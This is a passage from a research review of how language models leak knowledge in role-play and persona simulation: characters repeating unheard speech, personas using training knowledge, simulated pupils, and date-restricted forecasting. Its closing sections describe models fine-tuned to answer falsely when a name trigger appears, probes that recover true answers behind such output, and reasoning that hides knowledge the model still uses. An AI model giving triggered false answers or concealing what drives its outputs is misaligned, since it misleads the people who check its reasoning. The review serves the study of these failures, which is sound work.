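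SimpleToM found a similar gap, in which models recognised that Mary didn't know the chips were mouldy but still predicted that she would act as if she did. When a model speaks as a character, a single reply can both state the character's ignorance and reveal what the character shouldn't know, as in "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

The leak was largest, at 81.7 points, when the companion asked what was said. Net use was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next, so the characters were volunteering facts nobody had asked for.

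Larger models often leaked more. With the list of languages, net use rose from 13.9 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 82.7 in the 9-billion one. The smallest models may make less use of anything in the prompt, including a sentence in Japanese. But Gemma-4-31B leaked less than the 12-billion version (45.7 against 69.7), and directly stating that the character hadn't understood lowered its net use to 3.1.

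### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

A second set of scenes added actions the character couldn't see and messages the character couldn't read. In the final round, Zhang used 96 new scenes with invented characters, so the models couldn't have learned about the characters in training. Averaged over the 11 models, net use was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 35.6 for speech in an unknown language, 60.6 for hidden actions and 72.0 for private messages.

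These averages hide large differences within individual models. Mistral-Small-24B almost never repeated speech its character couldn't understand, but repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies. Gemma-4-12B scored 79 points for private messages and 24 for hidden actions. If a model had one general procedure for leaving out whatever a character missed, its scores should be more even.

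The leaks also persisted when Zhang tested four of the models after four neutral exchanges, with the original event still in the prompt. Net use was between 51 and 71 points for every kind of hidden fact.

The same four models also had to choose which of two places their character would search. Suppose a remark the character didn't hear puts the glove in the church in one version and in the stairwell in the other. The character should choose the church equally often in both. But changing the hidden place shifted the choice by 63 points for unheard speech, 55 for unknown languages, 49 for hidden actions and 56 for private messages.

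This is the silent kind of leak, as when Carla sets out a beer glass while saying she has no idea what is in the bottle. It may be the more serious kind for a simulation of how rumours spread, because someone checking only the dialogue could miss it.

### Proprietary models

Zhang also ran six proprietary models and the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the main language and hearing scenes. The companion always asked what was said.

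| Model | List of languages | Flag: not understood | Flag: inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 78.3 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. They also used the information at least 99% of the time when permitted, so they weren't simply withholding it in every case. DeepSeek's results show that size alone doesn't prevent leaks. Something in the other models' training probably does, but the experiment can't identify it.

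These runs used the lowest reasoning setting that each service allowed. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use under the list of languages fell from 26 points to 3, while its permitted use stayed at 100%. Most open-weight models didn't benefit in the same way. Across seven of them, turning on reasoning left the average leak of foreign speech about the same and reduced the average leak of unheard speech by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that reduction came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose leak dropped from 73 to 18.

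GLM-4.7-Flash did worse with reasoning. Its result for foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 points, where higher is worse. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its reply still gave the location of the wallet they had been discussing.

### The same facts in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B scored 51 points for leaking unheard speech in the first set of scenes but no more than 4 in the second, although the character could not hear the speech in either set. To find out why, Zhang took the second set's prompts and swapped in features from the first, one at a time and then all together. The table shows net use for six of the models.

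| Model | Original prompt | Character sheet swapped | Scene layout swapped | Question swapped | All features swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 60 | 85 | 71 | 100 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested | 21 |

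The "scene layout" is how the prompt organises the record of who said what and who could hear it. Changing only the layout took Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the description of the character mattered most. The open-weight models' average permitted use stayed between 80% and 100%, so the swaps didn't make the characters more talkative in general.

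If a model worked out what Mira had heard and wrote her line from that, it shouldn't be so sensitive to how the same information is arranged. Gemma's success with the original prompt may depend on recognising a familiar pattern in the input. Bortoletto and colleagues found a related weakness inside models, where a few random tokens made Noor's belief harder to decode.

The result also makes the proprietary models' low scores less reassuring. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point even when all the features were swapped, but this is only one of many possible alternative formats.

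### Character, author and narrator

Zhang suggests that the leak may come from the text models are trained on. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things that the characters failed to notice. A model trained on such text may write as someone who sees the whole scene, even when it is supposed to speak as one person in it.

If so, asking the model to write the character's line *as the scene's author* should make little difference. Zhang compared this approach with ordinary role-play and narration, using the same 11 open-weight models and the same question about what was said.

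| The model writes as | Net use, not understood | Net use, not heard | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 82 | 87 | 88% |
| The author of the character's line | 76 | 81 | 84% |
| A narrator | 95 | 97 | 98% |
| The character, with a rule to use only what they could perceive and understand | 62 | 68 | 79% |

A narrator is allowed to tell the reader what was said, so the high scores in that row confirm that the models had the information and don't count as failures. The author row is the one that tests the explanation, and its scores are within 6 points of those for role-play, as the explanation predicts.

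In an earlier experiment, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, simulated two strangers at a party trying to find a mutual friend, each with a private list of friends. When a single model scripted both speakers and could see both lists, the mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% when two models played the speakers and each saw only its own list.

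Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on scripts in which one model wrote both sides. Given only its own character's list, the trained model barely improved at cooperative tasks such as finding a mutual friend. In one example it opened by naming a friend, as the scripts did, without knowing whether the other person knew that friend. Models can therefore pick up habits from text that depend on knowing both sides, and use them when they know only one.

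This makes the explanation plausible but incomplete. An all-seeing position explains why the fact is available to the model, but not why the character says it. A competent novelist also knows what the mechanics said in Spanish, but wouldn't let a character who speaks no Spanish repeat it.

The similar scores for character and author could also come from something else the two prompts share. For instance, these models have been trained to answer questions helpfully, and the prompt contains the answer. That would fit with the models leaking more when the companion asks what was said. Running the scenes on base models, which haven't had this training, would help separate the two explanations. If the habit comes from fiction, base models should leak about as much. Neither explanation accounts for why Gemma-4-31B stops behaving well when the layout changes.

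### What an internal test would need

Zhang measured only what models wrote, not their activations. The separate question about what Mira heard doesn't make up for this, because a model may work out the answer only when asked. While speaking as Mira, it might never represent that she missed Alex's remark, or it might represent this and fail to use it.

A probe could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would train it to predict, from the activations just before Mira's reply, whether she perceived the event. The training scenes would need to express this in many formats, or the probe might detect only the word "false" in a flag. Researchers could then apply the probe to Gemma-4-31B in both layouts. If it worked only in the layout where Gemma's reply doesn't reveal the event, the model probably fails to work out Mira's ignorance in the other one. If it worked equally well in both,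 the problem would lie in how the model uses that information.

The twin scenes would also suit an interchange intervention, which would apply the logic of the tea and belief-router experiments to a character's own words. Suppose a model speaking as Mira doesn't mention the glove when she can't hear that it is in the church. We could then copy into that run a subspace from a run in which she can hear that the broom is in the stairwell. If the subspace encodes only whether Mira has access, she should now mention the glove from her own scene, but if it encodes the content of the speech, she should mention the broom. Copying in the other direction should stop a model that leaks from doing so, but only if the subspace controls access.

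*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) probed models during role-play for facts learned in training, and found that prompting a model to play a historical figure barely changed which statements its activations represented as true. Mira's case instead needs a probe for what she perceived.

### Filtering what the character knows

The remedies Zhang tested differ mainly in who determines what the character can perceive. With the list-first prompt, the model does this by listing what the character can perceive and understand before replying. In the first set of scenes, this prompt reduced net use by 65% on average and permitted use by only 2 points.

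The method works when the list is correct. Gemma-4-31B and three other models wrote correct lists and then leaked almost nothing in their replies. But some models made the mistake in the list instead of the reply. GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39–93% of cases.

With self-filtering, the model first rewrites the scene to leave out what the character can't perceive, then replies from the rewritten version. With the character view, the game's software does the filtering instead. It already tracks who perceived what, so it replaces each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." The table compares the two methods on six models, with net use first and permitted use in brackets.

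| Method | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 57 (90%) | 31 (92%) | 46 (79%) | 57 (94%) |
| Whole scene, plus a written rule | 34 (93%) | 32 (96%) | 27 (97%) | 31 (97%) |
| Self-filtering | 48 (94%) | 2 (63%) | 22 (82%) | 5 (53%) |
| Character view | 0 (89%) | 0 (88%) | 0 (81%) | 0 (91%) |

Self-filtering nearly stopped the leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed much of what the characters should have known. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's filter reduced one event to "Casey says something in Japanese" for a character who understood Japanese.

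Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, found the same fault in questions *about* characters. They examined SimToM, an earlier method in which a model deletes the events a character missed and then answers from the rest. On 50 false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 kept events the character didn't know about in 18% of cases and deleted events the character did know about in 30%. Their method leaves the story intact and has the model write out what the character does and doesn't know. Its corresponding error rates were 2% and 6%.

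Jeon and Lee also tried adding a deletion step after the model had written this out. With that step, GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-belief questions about group conversations that people leave and rejoin fell from 58.1% to 34.6%. They therefore recommend stating what a character doesn't know instead of hiding events.

This seems to be the opposite of Zhang's result, where hiding information works perfectly and stating the limit of the character's knowledge works only in part. The results differ because SimToM relies on the model to decide what to hide, while the character view relies on an accurate record. Jeon and Lee also tested questions about characters, which most of Zhang's models could already answer. Jeon and Lee's method might still help a model speak in character, since Zhang's list-first prompt has the model list only what the character perceived, not what they missed. Nobody in either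 study tested this.

Across all 11 open-weight models, the character view reduced average net use from 60.7 points to zero without lowering permitted use, and the hidden facts no longer affected where characters searched. Deleting the hidden events also stopped the leaks, but in four models tested, characters then mentioned what they could have observed, such as Alex putting something away, in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

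The zero is unsurprising, because a model can't repeat a fact that isn't in its prompt. The character view is therefore a good solution for a game designer, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at keeping perspectives apart. It also depends on a correct record of who perceived what.

A novel doesn't come with a record of which characters know what, so Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, built a memory system that labels each fact in a book with the characters who could know it. They tested it on 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. In 1,944 of these, the character should decline to answer because they couldn't know the fact.

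| Memory supplied to the model | Correct refusals | Correct answers when the character could know |
|---|---|---|
| Facts labelled for this character | 81.2% | 68.1% |
| The same facts without the restriction | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Facts with randomly assigned labels | 77.2% | 30.5% |

Three standard systems that search the whole book had correct refusal rates of only 9–11%. A high refusal rate is not enough on its own, because withholding facts at random also produces many refusals, as the last row of the table shows. Correct labels matter because they also let the character answer the other questions. However, Tang and colleagues used the same kind of label to decide which questions a character should refuse, and checked the labels by hand. Their scores therefore show what good labels can achieve, but not how easily an automatic system could produce them.

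### Longer simulated stories

Zhang's scenes are short and contain one hidden fact each. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from longer stories. The system turns 40 short stories and drama scripts into simulated worlds, stops each one partway through the original plot, and lets a model play the main characters from there. Each character's prompt includes a card with their personality, memories and private knowledge.

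The researchers interviewed the characters during the simulation. In the first interview, they checked for leaks by asking about a fact from another character's card. For example, Sela is following a woman called Yola, whose touch makes cups fill endlessly with water. The researchers asked Sela what happens when you put wine and fruit into a particular mug, which she had no way of knowing.

| Model | Characters who leaked | Share |
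|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6 of 74 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 73 | 10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9 of 76 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 75 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 71 | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 11 of 75 | 15% |

With so few leaks, the differences between models are too small to mean much. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88 of 100 verdicts.

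These rates are far below those of the open-weight models in the short scenes, but they aren't comparable because *ANIMASK* gives each character their own card but not the other characters' cards, which is already something close to a character view. The low rates are therefore less surprising than the fact that any characters leaked information at all.

The design of the cards may be partly responsible for the leaks. Each card can include a section headed "You do not know", and Sela's lists Yola's habit of drinking white wine mixed with fruit every morning. The list is meant to keep such facts from Sela, but it puts them in her prompt, and the same arrangement produced leaks in the short scenes. Some of the leaks could also be good guesses, which the audit can't measure because it has no twin version. Removing the list from half of the cards would show how much it contributes to the leaks.

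The audit also can't detect silent leaks, because it examines only the characters' answers in interviews.

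## Personas who should know less than the model learned in training

Filtering the prompt can hide a fact from a character only if the fact comes from the prompt. Zhang's character view can keep Alex's remark from Mira, but no filter can keep the physician in 1700 from knowing about antibiotics, because the model learned about them in training. A prompt writer can only instruct the model to write as somebody who doesn't know about them.

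This is a practical problem in survey research, where one model now answers a questionnaire about a product as a thousand different people, some of whom should never have heard of it. If the model's knowledge of the product leaks into their ratings, the leak is hard to spot because no rating is correct or incorrect. Asking a persona whether it knows the product doesn't help much, because that tests only what the persona says it knows.

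### Real items and invented twins

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, avoided this problem by having personas rate invented items too. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a real dietary supplement, with the invented "Psyllyer humb". The invented name looks similar and seems to belong to the same category, but there are no facts about it for a model to learn. If a persona's ratings don't depend on what the model learned in training, the two items should get about the same rating.

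The researchers used 178 obscure real items from six areas, including supplements, household chemicals and brands. Of these, 88 had a favourable record and 90 an unfavourable one. They generated 1,158 candidate twins and threw out 697 because at least one of the tested models answered that it recognised them. Five models from two companies then produced 145,560 ratings on a seven-point scale. In the main condition, the prompt described someone who knew little about the area and had never heard of the item.

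If $R_i$ is the average rating of real item $i$ and $T_i$ that of its twin, the measure over $n$ pairs is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i - T_i\right)$$

with $d_{\text{pos}}$ for the favourable items and $d_{\text{neg}}$ for the unfavourable ones.

In a separate check on two of the models, with 96 questions per model, the persona never claimed to know a real item. Yet in the main condition, personas rated favourable real items 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across the five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

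In a second condition, the prompt described an uninformed person but didn't mention the particular item. This persona gave the favourable twins an average of 3.37 and the real items 3.89, while an expert persona gave the real items 5.51. The uninformed persona's ratings therefore moved about a quarter of the way towards the expert's. This may slightly overestimate the leak, because the uninformed persona sometimes claimed to recognise the item.

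### Household chemicals and brands

For unfavourable items, the average difference was only 0.08 points, and its interval included zero. But this average combines areas where the effect runs in opposite directions, so bad news may still leak in some of them.

Lee and colleagues split the two differences into a part that both kinds of item share, $F$, and a part that follows the direction of the facts, $S$:

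$$F = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} + d_{\text{neg}}}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} - d_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

The two differences for household chemicals are 0.285 and −0.565. $F$ is half their sum, or −0.140, and $S$ is half the gap between them, or 0.425.

| Area | What the persona rates | $d_{\text{pos}}$ | $d_{\text{neg}}$ | $F$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | How safe it is around the home | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
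| Brands | How likely they are to buy from it | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |

The persona rated the chemicals with a good record as safer than their twins and the hazardous ones as less safe, as expected if the documented facts were influencing its ratings. It preferred real brands to invented ones whatever their record, perhaps only because the names seemed to belong to companies that exist. The $d_{\text{neg}}$ was −0.36 for household chemicals and food additives together and +0.44 for brands and civic organisations, so the two nearly cancel in the overall average.

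Lee and colleagues think the sign depends on how directly the question asks about the documented fact. But they grouped the areas this way after seeing the overall result, and the areas also differ in their items. Reading $F$ and $S$ as separate causes also requires assuming that good and bad facts move ratings by the same amount.

### Knowledge, silence or a guess from the name

At least three explanations could fit these ratings. The instruction to be ignorant may not suppress the model's knowledge at all. It may suppress the knowledge only in what the persona states, so that it still affects the ratings. Or the persona may be guessing from the form of the name, since a real chemical's name may sound more hazardous than an invented one.

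The expert comparison is evidence of at least some suppression, because an uninformed persona with full use of the model's knowledge should rate items much as the expert does. It is harder to rule out that the models guessed from the names. Without a persona, they rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than those of unfavourable items. Subtracting the twin's rating removes the effect of whatever the two names have in common, but the matching was imperfect, and each real item had only one twin.

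The study also has no human baseline. People who have never heard of psyllium husk might prefer it to "Psyllyer humb" too, so some of the difference may be realistic. All the researchers work for one company, Dalpha, so an independent replication would be useful.

A forecasting study separates knowledge from wording more cleanly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Some had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest resolved after the latest. In one prompt, they told the models to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023. This prompt sets a date rather than describing a persona, but the models must still answer as if they knew less than they learned in training.

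The researchers scored each probability $p$ with the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the older questions than on the newer ones, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. Human forecasters found the sets almost equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243, so the older questions weren't simply easier.

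The most useful comparison involves questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's stated training data extended past those resolution dates, but GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have seen in training. Both models received the same questions, so the form of the questions can't explain the difference.

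*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that stated training cutoffs are unreliable, because a model may know about events from a few months after its cutoff. If GPT-5.1 knew about such events, its score makes it look better than it is, and the real difference is larger. The comparison still covers only one pair of models.

The forecasts also suggest that instructions to ignore later knowledge do more to stop models from stating it than from using it. When the models wrote out their reasoning under the instruction, more than 98% of it contained no reference to later events, yet they kept their advantage on the older questions. Someone who checked only the text would therefore wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked. Models trained to reason referred to later events slightly less often but had a larger remaining gap (0.097 against 0.067).

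So the instruction has some effect, but it removes the knowledge from the model's words much more completely than from its answer. This is a plausible reading of Lee's ratings, but it isn't established, because the forecasting result doesn't show how much of the 0.32 points comes from the names.

### Characters outside their time and world

Researchers had already run into this problem in role-play tests. In 2023 Yunfan Shao and colleagues asked characters about things from outside their era, for example asking Beethoven whether he could write Python code. For *TimeChara* (2024), Ahn, Lee and colleagues interviewed characters from four novel series at fixed points in their stories. Harry Potter in his first year at school, for example, shouldn't know whom he will marry. The prompt told the model not to mention anything that happens later. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 90% of questions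 about past events that the character had attended, but to only 46% of questions about the future.

When the researchers supplied passages from the books but left out everything after the chosen moment, GPT-4o's score on future events rose only to 51%. The model already knew the books from training. A memory that limits each character to what they could know by a given point in a novel, like the one Tang and colleagues built, would have the same weakness with any book the model learned in training.

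Splitting the task did help. The model first worked out where in the series the event took place. If that was in the character's future, the next prompt included this fact and an instruction not to answer. GPT-4o's score on future events rose to 94.5%, while its score on events the character had attended fell from 90% to 83%, so it wasn't just refusing everything. GPT-4o could evidently withhold the fact once it had established that the event was in the character's future. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 29% to 47.5%.

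Some of the original failures may not be leaks of knowledge from training. Half of the sampled questions about a character's future already described the event, for example by asking Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school. A model could accept the question's premise and answer without using anything it had learned about the event in training.

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model recognises the limits of a character's knowledge and whether it stays within them. They asked a model playing William Shakespeare whether he knew what a smartphone was and, in a separate prompt, what he usually did when his smartphone battery died. Other questions concerned people from outside the character's world, such as Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. The model had to say whether Shakespeare knew her and, separately,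 choose who taught her chess from four answers and the option "I cannot answer that question".

The last two columns show how often a model recognised the limit but still answered the second question.

| Model | Recognised the limit | Declined to answer | Answered anyway: later time | Answered anyway: other world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
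| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

The first column may overstate the models' ability, since "no" was always the right answer. The prompt for the second question also included the instruction to "select the correct answer" and left out the character's limits. This wording may be why GPT-5.5 did so well on questions about smartphones and so badly on questions about Beth Harmon. The answer to a question about Shakespeare's own battery depends on who is speaking, whereas a question about Beth Harmon's teacher reads like a quiz question.

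A model can break a character's limits without leaking a fact if it answers falsely. On the questions about another world, GPT-4o recognised the limit and then chose the true answer in only 60 of 732 cases, fewer than if it had picked at random among the four answers each time it failed to decline. Mostly, it gave a false answer as Shakespeare. GPT-5.5 chose the true answer in 519 cases. When it played Beth Harmon herself, it answered the matching question correctly in 510 of those 519, so it clearly had the knowledge. It is unlikely to have guessed from the form of her name, which wouldn't reveal that an orphanage custodian taught her chess.

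GPT-4o declined the second question far more often when both questions were in one conversation. After it had answered that Shakespeare didn't know Beth Harmon, it declined in 80.6% of cases, up from 10.4%. Han and colleagues point out that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "no", though that may be good enough for somebody building a character. The result resembles Gu and colleagues' finding that models predicted Mary's behaviour better when her ignorance was stated in the prompt.

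Knowledge that comes up more often in training may be harder to suppress. Li and colleagues found that the date instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitical ones, which include heavily reported elections. In *CHARM*, models more often gave answers the character shouldn't know when the character was English-speaking or Spanish than when it was Korean or Indonesian. Neither study measured how often a fact appeared in the training data, so the link to frequency is a conjecture.

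### Simulated pupils

A simulated pupil has to lack skills as well as facts. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so that 52 − 27 comes out as 35. The model has to follow this wrong method without being influenced by the correct answer, 25. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models can't "unknow" a method they have learned, so the method still affects their reasoning when they play a novice.

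*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compares models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. Six models told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who might make mistakes scored 95.6% to 98.5%. The prompt included the text the pupils had read, so the high scores reflect a failure to imitate limited reading skill rather than the use of facts learned in training.

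Some of the excess may come from the instruction. If most pupils get a question right, the right answer is also the typical pupil's answer, and a model that gives it every time will score far above any typical pupil. The models also failed to reproduce the spread of the real class's scores, and random guessing came closer to it than any of them did.

Simulated learners sometimes show more knowledge than they should and sometimes less. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines 130 conversations between teachers and simulated learners, all containing at least one departure from the learner's assigned profile. The learner showed knowledge it shouldn't have in 67% of the departures in a subtraction lesson, 55% in a science lesson and 37% in an addition lesson. In 8% to 12% of departures, the learner recognised its own misconception or learned when it shouldn't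 have.

The researchers then reran situations in which a learner had shown too much knowledge. GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original subtraction and science learners, showed too much again in 62% of subtraction cases when given only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when also given the conversation. In science, the rate rose from 22% to between 33% and 47%. The researchers had picked cases where the learner failed in conversation, which biased the comparison towards finding more failures there. However, the rate was also higher when the model generated new versions of the learner's earlier replies.

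In Xu and colleagues' study, more capable models generally had fewer recurrences, but Balog and Bakken found that stronger models were less like real pupils. The prompts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues gave each learner a detailed profile of what they knew and which mistakes they made. A more capable model can follow such a profile more closely, whereas a prompt for "a typical pupil" doesn't specify any mistakes to make. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce recurrences. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 had slightly fewer on isolated questions but more in conversation.

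### Personas described as experts

If a persona's description controlled what knowledge the model could use, describing the persona as an expert or as uneducated should change the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested this with nine models on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. An expert persona matched to the task helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the persona. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks with a suitably focused expert. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks with a very narrowly specialised expert, and improved on half as many.

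The persona's education level had an inconsistent or negligible effect on many tasks, so a model told that it is uneducated doesn't reliably lose the knowledge an uneducated person would lack. The models were answering test questions and hadn't been asked to make a novice's mistakes, so this isn't quite a failure of role-play.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that giving a persona an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. They took the worst result from a set of such personas, so a typical name does much less harm. Still, it is risky to treat a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model has successfully portrayed someone who knows less, since a name is no reason to know less algebra.

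Describing a persona as an expert can also interfere with recall. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites a study called PRISM, in which expert personas hurt performance on tasks that required retrieving knowledge but helped on tasks that depend more on behaviour learned in later training.

### Restricting what the model can use

Balog and Bakken got the model to answer more like real pupils by limiting how much of the text it could use. The model first extracted a small number of statements from the text, then had to answer from those alone. This resembles the character view and works for the same reason, but it can't remove what the model knew before it read the text.

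In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) suggest using two models to handle knowledge in the weights. A base model writes the replies, because base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, though less often than people make them. A second model estimates how likely a person with the given background would be to know a fact used in the reply, and accepts the reply with that probability. If the reply is rejected, the base model tries again with an instruction not to use that fact. Kang and colleagues are still exploring this idea and report no results. The retry also depends on an instruction to ignore a fact, which failed in the forecasting study.

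The more direct approach is to remove the knowledge by changing the model's weights. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to create simulated novices for human students to teach. If the novice is already too competent, the students may stop explaining and accept its answers. Removing knowledge works better for a single novice than for a survey, where the same model may have to play someone who has never heard of psyllium husk and then a pharmacist who recommends it.

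## What a simulated agent can draw on

A model playing the physician in 1700 still has facts about antibiotics in its weights. Researchers may be able to decode these facts, and the model may use or state them. For example, the physician might treat a patient with mouldy bread instead of bleeding because of what the model learned about penicillin, without ever mentioning it. Removing this knowledge from the weights would limit every character the model plays.

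### A name that triggers wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he would call 31 + 24 = 65 true. In another set, he thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

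The researchers then trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either. The two answers differ on Bob's prompts, where the model gives Bob's wrong answer. On these prompts, probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. They then calculate how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's it recovers:

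$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, scoring 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. This method uses the activations after each of the two possible answers, so the model might have worked out which answer was right only after seeing it. But an ordinary probe that used only activations from the prompt recovered 68% on the same hard questions.

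In some of these results, the model may have used the right answer to work out Bob's. Bob's rule for addition refers to the true sum, so the model may well compute 55 before accepting 65. The hemisphere questions are better evidence that the model represents right answers it doesn't need, because Bob's rule there depends only on longitude. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on these questions, even on hard ones, so the activations apparently carried the right hemisphere even though Bob's answer didn't depend on it.

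Fine-tuning created Bob, whereas most personas come from a prompt. The result may still extend to them, given the similar finding for prompted historical figures in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*

### The text behind a false answer

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) asked a similar question about facts in the prompt. Each text describes two people, giving a country, a job and a favourite food for each. The researchers wanted to read all six facts from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions.

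Linear probes first find the names, countries, jobs and foods. A second step works out who goes with what, using a subspace that carries the binding labels Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier. For the activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ at two tokens, the match is

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

where $U$ holds 50 directions out of 5,120 and $S$ weights each by how strongly it affects binding. If "Laos" matches "Alice" better than "Bob", the method reads off that Alice lives in Laos.

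The researchers trained these propositional probes on simple template sentences. They then tried to make the model answer falsely, either by putting "Always answer the opposite" before the text or by fine-tuning it to give wrong answers in Spanish. The table shows how often all six facts were right, before and after.

| Text | Change | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | "Always answer the opposite" | 100% → 7% | 97% → 98% |
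| Short stories | "Always answer the opposite" | 93% → 4% | 55% → 55% |
| Stories in Spanish | "Always answer the opposite" | 40% → 6% | 26% → 24% |
| Stories in Spanish | Fine-tuning | 40% → 0% | 26% → 9% |

This is a real test because the instruction comes before the text, so it could have changed how the model processed every later sentence. The probes would then have read a distorted version of the text.

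Counting only perfect sets of six exaggerates the contrast, though. On a measure that gives partial credit, the model's score on the template sentences fell from 1.00 to 0.49, about what it would get with four of the six facts right. The instruction often failed to reverse the answers.

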